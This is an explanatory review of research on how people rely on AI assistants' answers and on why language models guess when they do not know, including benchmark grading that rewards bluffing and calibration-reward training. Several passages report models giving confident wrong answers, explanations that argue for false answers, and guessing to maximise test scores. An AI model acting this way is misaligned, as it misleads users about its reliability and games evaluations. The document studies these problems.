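If true claims were easier to defend than false ones, people could judge an answer by questioning the assistant about it. Jones and colleagues found that true claims were easier to defend only under some conditions. They combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments, leaving out those in which the assistant's record could distort the comparison. People who disagreed with the assistant changed their minds 81% of the time when it argued for the truth and 71% of the time when it argued for a falsehood.

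The estimated advantage of the truth depended on how confident people were beforehand. It was about one percentage point among those who had been 50% confident and about 17 points among those who had been 90% confident. The increase was almost entirely because people who were right were harder to mislead when they were more confident. Even at 90% confidence, they would switch to the wrong answer an estimated 60% of the time.

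The truth therefore helps least when users don't already know the answer and need to ask. Discussion also mattered. When the assistant only said an answer was correct, without discussing it, people were no more likely to switch to a true answer than to a false one.

Human advisers were worse than the model at defending falsehoods. In the fifth conversation of the fourth experiment, human advisers convinced 65% of people when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood, while the model convinced 78% and 63% respectively. The experiment was too small to establish that the truth's advantage differs between human advisers and the model. Earlier research found a larger advantage for the truth when two models debated in front of a human judge.

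### Trust ratings and behaviour

People may rate an assistant as unreliable and still follow it. In Jones and colleagues' first experiment, participants who had received four wrong answers rated the assistant's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet 61% switched to its answer in the fifth conversation. Trust surveys can therefore fail to show how much people rely on a system.

Islam and colleagues built CoSLR, a system that helps researchers search for papers and write literature reviews. It stops at several points until the user confirms a step. After about 15 minutes with the system, 63 students, researchers and professionals rated from 1 to 5 how far they trusted its summaries and reports without further human checking. Of the 63, 22 chose 4 or 5, 22 chose 3, and 19 chose 1 or 2.

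Islam and colleagues conclude that about a third of participants would accept unchecked summaries. However, the researchers asked about trust, and no participant completed a full review, so the study does not show how many would have skipped the checks. It still gives a reason to doubt that a confirmation button ensures checking, because a user who already trusts the text can click it without checking.

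### What improves judgement

Feedback and payment together made people better at telling right advice from wrong. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, conducted online with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each question they answered correctly, and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the other participants rejected 20.0%. They also accepted slightly more of its right answers (92.2% against 87.6%), so they were not just more suspicious of the chatbot overall.

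With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, this improvement would raise the share of accepted answers that are right from about 81% to 86%, still below the tenant's 90%. The same people received both payment and feedback, so the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. Marcoccia and colleagues' results suggest that payment alone has some effect, and Jones and colleagues' results suggest that feedback alone does too. A user who cannot check an answer may have a lot at stake, but she gets no immediate feedback.

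The evidence on expertise is mixed. Participants in Jones and colleagues' experiments who claimed more knowledge of a subject answered more questions correctly on their own, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced", so the experiments provide little evidence about professionals. In the CoSLR survey, 30.0% of researchers and 43.5% of other participants gave high trust ratings, but the group was so small that this difference could easily be due to chance.

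Willingness to think hard may matter more than subject knowledge. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, these people and those who scored higher on a short reasoning test did better when the chatbot was wrong, while people who trusted AI more did worse. These are differences between people, so they do not show that training someone to think harder would have the same effect.

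### The cost of rejecting right answers

Users who ignore AI avoid its mistakes but also miss its correct answers. Shaw and Nave's first experiment allows a rough estimate of what they lose, because access to the chatbot was random. If the chatbot had been right 80% of the time and people had used it in the same way, they would have got about 63% of the questions right, compared with 45.8% without it. Assuming the same pattern of use, access would have improved their results as long as the chatbot was right more than about 36% of the time.

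Ignoring AI can lower accuracy more when time is short. In the second experiment, some participants had 30 seconds per question. Those who used the chatbot at most once answered 34.0% of questions correctly. Those who used it more often answered 71.3% correctly when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. With a chatbot that is right 80% of the time, they would average about 59%. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

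People tend to make the opposite mistake with human advisers and trust them too little. Marcoccia and colleagues cite research in which people moved only about a third of the way towards an adviser's estimate, when averaging it with their own would have been more accurate. In the last conversation of Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, participants rejected 35% of right answers from human advisers and 22% of right answers from the model. But they also accepted far fewer wrong answers from human advisers than from the model.

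The better pattern depends on the stakes, as it did with the warning that made the tenant more cautious. Suppose the chatbot is right 80% of the time and a wrong answer harms the tenant only as much as a right one helps her. Her average gain would be about 0.50 if she treated its answers as participants treated the model's, and 0.45 if she treated them as participants treated human advice. At her actual stakes, the averages are −0.51 and −0.07. The warier pattern, the one participants used for human advice, is then much better, but she would do better still by setting the answer aside.

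## Warnings, stated uncertainty and sources as help for the user

To help people judge an answer, developers can add a warning, a statement of how sure the model is, an explanation or links to sources. They can also make the answer take more effort to accept. Any of these may make people more cautious, but a tenant asking about her lease needs to become more cautious about wrong answers in particular.

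A simple way to separate the two effects is to subtract the share of wrong answers that people follow from the share of right answers that they follow. The difference is 0 for someone who follows everything, rejects everything or tosses a coin, and 100 points for someone who follows every right answer and no wrong ones. If a warning lowers both shares by 20 points, the difference stays the same.

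### Stated uncertainty

A language model gives a probability to each word it could write next. When it answers a multiple-choice question, researchers can read the probabilities of the letters A to D and treat the probability of the chosen letter as the model's internal confidence. Users normally see only the text, so they have to guess the model's confidence from its wording.

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, compared models' internal confidence in their answers with users' guesses about how likely those answers were to be correct. They tested GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions of high-school to professional level, and a small version of GPT-4o on short-answer trivia questions. For the trivia, they asked the model whether its own answer was true and used the probability it assigned to "true"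 as its confidence. They deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so the models were right 50% to 63% of the time.

In the first experiments, 122 people read each question with the model's ordinary explanation and estimated the probability that its answer was right. The table compares their estimates with the models' internal confidence. Calibration error is the average difference, in percentage points, between confidence and accuracy across bands of confidence. Discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

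| | Model's internal confidence | Users, ordinary explanation | Users, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, calibration error | 10.4 | 26.4 | 15.0 |
| PaLM 2, calibration error | 15.4 | 29.1 | 22.5 |
| GPT-4o, calibration error | 14.1 | 16.5 | 11.1 |
| GPT-3.5, discrimination | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| PaLM 2, discrimination | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o, discrimination | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

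On the multiple-choice questions, users' confidence was off by 26 to 29 points on average, mainly because they overestimated the models' accuracy. Their confidence was much better calibrated on the trivia questions, but they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations did not convey it to users.

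In the next experiments, Steyvers and colleagues prompted the models to begin with the wording "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure", and also varied the length of the explanation. The 179 participants had more confidence in answers with more certain wording. Longer explanations also increased their confidence, but did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

The last column of the table shows estimates of what would happen if the wording matched the model's internal confidence. The researchers based these on existing ratings rather than a new trial, keeping only those for which the wording happened to match. For GPT-3.5, "not sure" counted as a match up to 65% internal confidence and "sure" above 75%. They chose these cut-offs because they gave the best results on the same data, which biases the estimates in the method's favour. Averaged over all possible cut-offs, GPT-3.5 users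 would have had a calibration error of about 20 points and discrimination of 0.65, which is still better than with ordinary explanations.

Matched wording did not improve the answers that people gave. They could recognise a doubtful answer but did not know enough to replace it with a better one. After rating each multiple-choice answer, participants chose an option themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the model's. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

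The tenant is in a better position, because she can set a doubtful answer aside. This example assumes that her chatbot is right 80% of the time, and that her confidence follows one bell curve for right answers and another of equal width for wrong ones. With discrimination of 0.59, she could at best gain less than 10p per question by acting only on the answers she trusts most. With 0.69, she could gain about £5 by acting on about a fifth of the right answers and 7% of the wrong ones. If her confidence were as informative as GPT-3.5's internal confidence, she could gain about £12.

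These gains depend on the user knowing how much confidence is enough to rely on an answer, and on the model's stated confidence being useful, which depends on its training. The three models are also old, so current models may not make exactly the same errors.

### Confident wording across languages

How much stated uncertainty helps users also depends on how they interpret the words. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) tested GPT-4o and two Llama models on about 7,500 exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. The prompts included example answers with phrases such as "I think" or "It's definitely", because models rarely state how confident they are unless asked. Native or advanced speakers then rated how certain the models' phrases sounded.

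When GPT-4o used strong wording in English, it was wrong 11% of the time, compared with about 15% in Japanese and German, 16% in French and 18% in Mandarin. The smaller Llama model was wrong in 38% of its strongly worded English answers and 77% of its strongly worded German ones. For both Llama models, accuracy was about the same whether the wording was weak or strong, so users could learn almost nothing about an answer's accuracy from its wording.

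Rathi and colleagues recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw hard geography questions, half in English, with only the opening words of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...". They chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on strongly worded replies 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese.

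GPT-4o hedged much more in Japanese than in English, using weak wording in 59% of its Japanese answers. Participants also relied more on hedged replies in Japanese than in English, so the extra hedging may not protect Japanese speakers. Hedging is common in ordinary Japanese, and a phrase like "I think" may therefore be less of a warning. A developer who tests a phrase on English speakers and then translates it could misjudge its effect.

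The researchers estimated the risk of relying on a wrong answer by multiplying how often people relied on strong wording by how often strongly worded answers were wrong. For GPT-4o, the estimated risk was 7.5% in English and 11.7% in Japanese. The two rates came from different questions and participants never saw a complete answer, so the study cannot show how often people accept right answers and reject wrong ones.

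Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones, so leaving out expressions of confidence does not solve the problem.

### Disclaimers and highlighted words

A disclaimer is the simplest measure, because the developer adds the same sentence to every answer. *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, the trial in which 400 people answered questions before and after seeing AI advice, included a reminder to verify the information and adapt it to the user's own problem. The reminder appeared with both right and wrong advice, so it could only prompt people to think harder and could not show them which advice to reject.

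A second group saw the same advice with some words highlighted. Red marked words to which GPT-4o had given a probability below about 37%, and pink marked those between about 37% and 61%. The highlighting should direct people to the weak points of an answer. A third group received an argument for one option and had to work out which option it supported. The table shows the results for the law school admission questions, again counting only cases where a person's first answer differed from the advice.

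| Advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlighting | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| With answer left implicit | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The disclaimer clearly improved the ratio between the two rates, from 1.17 to 1.62. But this was the only clear improvement in twelve comparisons of the ratio, including those from a second task in which people guessed the number of beans in a jar, so it could be luck. The law results also rest on just two questions.

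Some other evidence suggests that the disclaimer worked. Among people who followed the advice on the law questions, only those who saw a disclaimer gained less confidence when the advice was wrong than when it was right. But participants saw the disclaimer only four times, and people who see the same warning every day may learn to ignore it. The researchers suggest showing warnings only when errors are especially likely, which requires the system to predict when that is the case.

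Highlighting made people follow less of the wrong advice, but they also seemed to follow less of the right advice. One likely reason is that the probability of a word differs from the probability that a statement is true. When a model generates the statement that the tenant's lease "allows" early departure, the probability may be split between "allows", "permits" and "lets", so each word has a low probability even if the model's internal confidence in the fact is high. A false statement can also consist entirely of words that are highly probable in context.

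People shown highlighting also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than people shown plain advice did. On the law questions, their confidence rose more after they wrongly followed or rejected the advice than after they made the right choice. A user could easily mistake this general distrust of the advice for careful judgement.

### Explanations

A model can explain a wrong answer as readily as a right one, even though an explanation should help people find mistakes by showing them the reasoning. For the experiment in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, the researchers asked ChatGPT to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. The 308 participants then saw answers with or without these explanations, and with or without three links to sources.

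| Answer came with | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −5 points |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5 points |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3 points |

The gap is negative in the first two rows because the researchers chose questions that most people in a pilot study had got wrong, so the false answers often seemed more plausible.

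Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. They also made people more confident and less curious. When a right answer had no sources, 71% of participants wanted to ask a follow-up question if there was no explanation, compared with 28% if there was one. For wrong answers, the figures were 65% and 28%. Explanations therefore discouraged many people from asking about wrong answers, where follow-up questions were most needed.

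In interviews for the same study, many participants took ChatGPT's explanation as a fairly accurate account of how it had reached its answer. But the explanation is an argument for the answer, and the model may have reached that answer in a different way.

Users also gained little from prompts such as asking ChatGPT to explain step by step or say why it might be wrong. The 16 people in the interview study repeated their tasks with such prompts and ended with the same answer as before in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in eight.

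### Sources

Sources were the only addition in that experiment that made people follow more right answers and fewer wrong ones. Unlike an explanation, which is more of the model's own text, a link gives the user evidence from outside the model.

Even so, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. On average, participants opened at least one link about a quarter of the times they could. When the assistant was wrong, those who opened a link gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who did not. Participants chose whether to click, so part of this difference may be because more careful people were more likely to open links.

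Even among those who opened a link, 63% gave the wrong answer. The links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and the questions were simple, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Many people were still unable or unwilling to find the right passage and compare it with the answer.

The tenant's task would be harder. A link to a housing statute helps her only if it opens and she can find and understand the section that applies to her kind of lease. She also has to notice any exception the chatbot has left out. A housing lawyer could do all this in minutes.

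If a user can't do this, links may only reassure them. When answers were wrong and had no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale. Some participants wrote that links made an answer more credible, and 29 wrote that they had rejected answers because they had no links. But the researchers had added and removed links at random, so a lack of links was not evidence against an answer.

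The experiment did not test bad sources. In the interview study, one participant became less confident after finding that some links did not open or contained nothing relevant. Someone who had not clicked the links would not have noticed these problems.

### Visible contradictions

Some wrong answers contradict themselves. In the same experiment, one answer claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Three of the 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this. People followed these explanations 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong explanations without contradictions.

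The researchers compared different questions rather than adding or removing these contradictions, so some other difference between the questions may have affected the results. None of the right explanations had a contradiction, so it is also unclear how often people would reject a right answer because of a slip in its explanation.

About 70% of people followed the contradictory answers even though the texts were under 180 words and required no expert knowledge. A contradiction between two clauses in a legal argument would be harder to spot. The researchers suggest software that finds and highlights contradictions, but they did not test this. Such software would also not flag an answer that is wrong but doesn't contradict itself.

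### Friction

Another approach is to make people think before they can accept an answer. Before chatbots were common, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this in *To Trust or to Think*. Participants looked at pictures of meals and replaced the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI made suggestions and identified the right ingredient 75% of the time.

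Some people saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to choose for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. These three kinds of friction had similar effects, so the researchers combined their results. When the AI picked the wrong ingredient to remove, people followed it 64% of the time without friction and 48% with it. Friction raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 27%, but people with no AI got 49% right on the same meals.

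Across all the meals, friction made almost no difference. People chose the right ingredient to remove 57% of the time with friction and 56% without it. Since about a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, these figures imply that friction lowered accuracy from about 72% to 67% when the AI was right, which offset most of the gain when it was wrong.

People tended to like and trust a design less when they did better with it in cases where the AI was wrong, which gives companies a reason not to use such designs. On the full task of choosing both ingredients, only people who enjoy effortful thinking clearly made more correct choices with the designs when the AI was wrong.

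*To Rely or Not to Rely?* tested friction more recently, this time with implicit answers from a language model. On the law questions, these widened the gap between how often people followed good and bad advice from 10 to 21 points, but the change in the ratio between the two rates could be due to chance. In the bean-jar task, people saw the model's working without the final calculation. They followed 67% of good advice and 57% of bad advice, compared with 91% and 85% for plain advice, if any move towards the suggested number counts as following it. The gap hardly changed, so implicit answers mostly made people use the advice less.

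That trial cannot show whether answering first helps, because everyone in it did so. Answering first is not enough on its own. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments also answered first, and most of those who were unsure still switched to the answer of an assistant that had been wrong every time.

### Better judgement or less reliance

Sources have the best evidence of helping users tell correct AI answers from incorrect ones, provided that the sources are accurate and people can use them. Matching a model's wording to its internal confidence also looks promising, but the evidence comes from ratings that researchers selected afterwards, and people's own answers did not improve. Disclaimers helped people tell correct answers from incorrect ones in one of two tasks. Highlighting and implicit answers mostly made people rely less on AI, while explanations mostly made them rely on it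 more.

Because of this difference, highlighting helps only when mistakes are serious, while sources help either way. The results for the law questions can be applied to a chatbot that is right 80% of the time. If a user loses as much from a wrong answer as they gain from a right one, highlighting lowers the average value of the advice from 0.42 to 0.34 per question. At the tenant's stakes, where a wrong answer loses nine times as much, highlighting raises the average from −0.48 to −0.27. In the experiment that tested sources, adding links to an answer without an explanation raises the average from 0.38 to 0.45 at the lower stakes and from −0.87 to −0.64 at the tenant's.

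But none of these measures made people good enough judges to do better than a fixed rule. Following every answer would give 0.60 at the lower stakes, and setting every answer aside would give 0 at the tenant's stakes. The experiments used hard questions and advice that was wrong half the time, so people might judge an ordinary chatbot's answers better.

Measures like these may be more useful for deciding which answers to check. A tenant who can pay £20 for a reliable adviser should act on an answer without checking it only if it is at least 98% likely to be right. If the chatbot stated accurate probabilities, she could pay the adviser to check only the answers with at least a 20% but less than a 98% chance of being right.

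## Why models guess when they do not know

The tenant would have fewer wrong answers to catch if the chatbot said "I don't know" whenever it was likely to be wrong. Models often answer anyway, even when the user asks them not to guess. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

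The researchers, from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, explain such guesses in two steps. Pretraining produces a model that makes up facts it had no way to learn. Later training fails to stop this, because most tests reward a guess over an admission of ignorance. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the peer-reviewed version by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, appeared in *Nature* in April 2026 and adds an experiment.

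### Producing true statements and recognising them

Even a model trained only on true statements will generally produce some false ones. Kalai and colleagues prove this by showing that producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones.

Their proof uses an imaginary test. Half of its statements are valid ones of the kind found in the training data, and the other half are plausible errors picked at random. Any language model can take the test, because it gives every statement a probability. If there are |E| possible errors, a statement counts as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The share of errors in the text that the model generates, err, then satisfies

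err ≥ 2 × err<sub>iiv</sub> − |V|/|E| − δ

Here err<sub>iiv</sub> is the share of the test that the model misclassifies ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"). The error rate is at least twice the misclassification rate minus two corrections. The first correction is the number of valid statements divided by the number of possible errors, which is small when a question has many wrong answers and few right ones. The second, δ, measures poor calibration as the gap between the total probability the model gives to the statements it accepts and those statements' share of the training text.

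Both ways of failing the test produce the factor of two. Each false statement makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model generates any false statement it accepts with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. Valid statements that the model rejects count half as much in the test as in the training text. Apart from δ, the model gives all the statements it rejects the same total probability as the training text does. The valid ones can take up at most |V|/|E| in total, so the rest goes to errors.

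Suppose a model has to give the birthday of someone its training data never mentioned. With no information about the date, it gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. This is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the test. The first correction is 1/364 and δ is zero, so the error rate must be at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The actual error rate is 364/365, also 99.7%.

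A model that always output "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would predict text very badly and its calibration error, δ, would be large. Pretraining tends to keep δ small, because a model with a large δ could predict text better just by rescaling its probabilities. The bound is therefore informative about base models. Reinforcement learning has a different objective and can make calibration worse, as it did for GPT-4, so a finished chatbot could in principle make far fewer errors than the bound implies.

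### Facts that appear only once

Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only by seeing them. To estimate how many it has never seen, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose someone reads 100 randomly chosen birthday notices, and 20 are about people who appear only once. The chance that the next notice is about someone new is roughly 20%. Similarly, if 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear exactly once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

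The full bound has correction terms. With *N* training examples, of which a share sr appear exactly once, it holds with at least 99% probability that

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

For birthdays, the two middle terms subtract about one percentage point with a billion examples, leaving 19% before δ. With a million examples, they subtract about 12 points, leaving 8%. The simple rule therefore needs a very large amount of data.

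The bound also assumes that the right answers are random and unrelated to one another. Many real facts are easier, since a model that has never seen a person's native language stated can often infer it from their country. The bound assumes too that questions come up in the same proportions as in the training data, so people who ask mostly about obscure subjects should expect more errors than it suggests. Errors in the training data would also raise the error rate. Kalai and colleagues report that an empirical study by Miao and Kearns (2026) largely confirms the predicted relationship between hallucination, facts that appear only once in the training data, and calibration.

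Rarity in the training data does not explain every error. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, as expected for facts that appear many times. But they have often invented references, even though paper titles also appear repeatedly, on personal web pages and in reference lists. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

Models can also guess when asked to count letters. When Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered 2 or 3, though there is only one. Such models process text in chunks rather than letters, which makes counting letters hard. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before answering, spelled out the word and counted correctly.

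### Right-or-wrong grading

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. It takes two lines to prove that "I don't know" can never beat a guess under this rule:

1. "I don't know" always scores 0.
2. An answer with probability *p* of being right scores *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p* on average, and *p* is never below 0.

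When a test marks answers only as right or wrong, "I don't know" earns no credit, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten benchmarks that were prominent in mid-2025 and found that nine used this kind of grading.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
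| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Program checks the output | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Model compares with answer key | None |
| WildBench | Real users' requests | Model grades from 1 to 10 | Partial |
| BBH | Hard reasoning tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH (hardest level) | Competition mathematics | Model compares with answer key | None |
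| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing software | Repair passes tests or fails | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert academic questions | Multiple choice, or model compares with answer key | None |

Even the WildBench benchmark may favour guessing. Its grading instructions assign 3 or 4 points to a response that does not meaningfully help the user, which could include "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair response with factual errors. Several benchmarks also use a model to grade answers, and these models sometimes accept long wrong answers, which also rewards bluffing.

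Test scores affect models because developers use them to choose training data, training methods and the version to release. The same grading can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) argues that a model trained this way on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, earns points only for the right number, so the reward does not train it to decline to answer.

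Kalai and colleagues show that a less reliable model can score higher on accuracy. They gave two of OpenAI's smaller models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark, first without mentioning scoring and then with an instruction to guess if unsure.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
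| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

Without the instruction to guess, o4-mini had higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. With the instruction, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Much of the original difference therefore came from how readily the models answered rather than from a difference in knowledge.

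### Stating a penalty for wrong answers

Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks subtract points for wrong answers and state the penalty in each question. Each question would also include an instruction to answer only if the model's confidence is above a threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. As in the tenant's calculation, with the penalty in place of her loss, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *t*. The table shows the calculation for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

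| Threshold *t* | Penalty for a wrong answer | Average score of answering |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.6 |
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.2 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 |

The first version of the paper states a penalty of 2 for *t* = 0.75, but the formula gives 3, which the *Nature* version uses. With a penalty of 2, guessing would raise a model's expected score whenever its chance of being right was above 67%, rather than 75%.

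Some human exams have long penalized wrong answers, including India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT. Some AI developers do the same when testing models. Kalai and colleagues cite the "net score" in Anthropic's report on its model Claude Opus 4.6, which adds 1 for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This rewards guessing whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right, well below the tenant's 90%.

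If a test states its penalty for wrong answers, there is no need to agree on a single correct penalty. One model can then do best under every penalty by changing how often it abstains. Without a stated penalty, a model that answers more often scores higher under some penalties, and a model that abstains more often scores higher under others.

Kalai and colleagues tested whether such scoring would encourage developers to adopt a simple method for reducing hallucinations, in which a model answers a question twice and abstains if it judges that the two answers disagree. They tried the method on SimpleQA with four leading models in February 2026. Each cell below gives the average score without the method, then with it.

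| | Accuracy, scoring not stated | Penalty of 1, not stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The method lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a penalty of 1, the method raised every score, whether or not the models were told about the penalty. This suggests that the developer's incentive changes mainly because of the penalty itself. Telling the models about the penalty also improved their scores, even without the method.

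The method also slightly raised scores when the instructions stated that there was no penalty. But in that setting, the researchers changed the method to make the model choose the better of its two answers and never abstain, so the result does not show that abstaining can improve accuracy.

Telling the models the penalty for a wrong answer did not stop them from guessing too often when the penalty was high. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by answering nothing. They had the right instructions but overestimated how often their answers were correct.

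### Whether a model can tell when to abstain

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that better grading cannot solve the problem, because a language model has no way to detect that it lacks a basis for an answer. On this view, "I don't know" is just another phrase that a model learns to produce in certain contexts.

The SimpleQA results count against the strong form of this claim. When GPT-5-mini could abstain, about 43% of the answers it gave were right. When told to guess, it answered another 62% of the questions, but the share of all questions it got right rose by only 5.8 points. If it still got the earlier ones right, fewer than one in ten of the extra answers was correct. It had mostly abstained on the questions it could not answer. The internal confidence that Steyvers and colleagues measured also separated right answers from wrong ones much better than chance. Training can use this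 signal even if it does not amount to access to the truth.

There is some direct evidence that it does. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) added a reward for "I don't know" to reinforcement learning with an answer key. Moderate rewards significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models. The objection still has some force because the losses at high penalties show that the signal is far from perfect.

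It is less clear how much of today's hallucination comes from grading. The two-line proof shows what a model should do to maximise its score, but not how strongly benchmark scores have shaped any particular model. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for not abstaining as causes, but do not separate them empirically. It proposes separating them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. A model is about equally unable to recall the facts for both kinds of question, but an honest reply would differ between them.

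*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (Mohsin, Umer and colleagues, 2025) claims that hallucination is inevitable for any model. Its proof lists all possible models and questions, then defines a set of correct answers in which the answer to the first question differs from the first model's answer, the answer to the second question differs from the second model's, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once.

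But this theorem's definition of hallucination includes any mismatch with the correct answer, even "I don't know". It proves that no model can answer everything correctly, which Kalai and colleagues also accept. They describe a program that uses a calculator and a fixed list of questions and answers, and says "I don't know" to everything else. This program never states a falsehood, but it would be little help to the tenant unless the list covered her lease.

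### Search, degrees of error and ambiguous questions

Search tools reduce hallucinations by supplying facts that a model did not learn, but they do not remove the incentive to guess. Suppose a search finds the right answer to 90 of 100 questions, and a guess at any of the other ten is right one time in ten. A model that guesses scores 91 with nine wrong answers, while a model that abstains scores 90 with none. Right-or-wrong grading still ranks the model that guesses higher. Search also does not help with mistakes such as miscounting letters.

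In this argument, every answer is right, wrong or an abstention. A birthday that is one day out counts the same as one six months out, and a biography with one false detail counts the same as one that is entirely false. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the capacity of a lift. A model can also express doubt without abstaining, for example by giving a season instead of a date, but such an answer does not fit naturally into any of the three categories.

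Some answers are wrong only because the question was ambiguous. In an example from Kalai and colleagues, a user asks about phones and means landlines, but the model describes mobile phones. A grader who sees only the question and the answer cannot detect the mistake. It might be better for the model to ask which kind the user meant, but most benchmarks give no credit for asking.

Users also rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge. Benchmark instructions can include a penalty, such as losing nine points for a wrong answer. When the tenant asks whether she can leave with a month's notice, the model has to infer from her question how serious a mistake would be for her.

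## Training a model to state how sure it is

If a model states how likely its answer is to be right, it does not have to infer how serious a mistake would be for the tenant. She can compare the number with her own 90% threshold, and someone with less to lose can use a lower one. This works only if the number is accurate, so developers have begun to score a model's stated confidence as well as its answer during training.

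### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added a score for confidence to reinforcement learning with an answer key. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. Training on each question goes like this:

1. The model reasons about the question and gives an answer.
2. It writes a short analysis of what might be wrong with the answer, then states a confidence *q* between 0 and 1.
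3. A program compares the answer with the key and sets *c* to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
4. The program calculates the reward from *c* and *q*.
5. The model makes 32 attempts at the question, and the algorithm makes attempts with above-average rewards more likely.

The reward is

*c* − (*q* − *c*)²

The first part rewards a right answer. The second subtracts a penalty called the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for grading weather forecasts. An answer given with full confidence earns 1 if it is right and −1 if it is wrong. At 60% confidence, those scores become 0.84 and −0.36.

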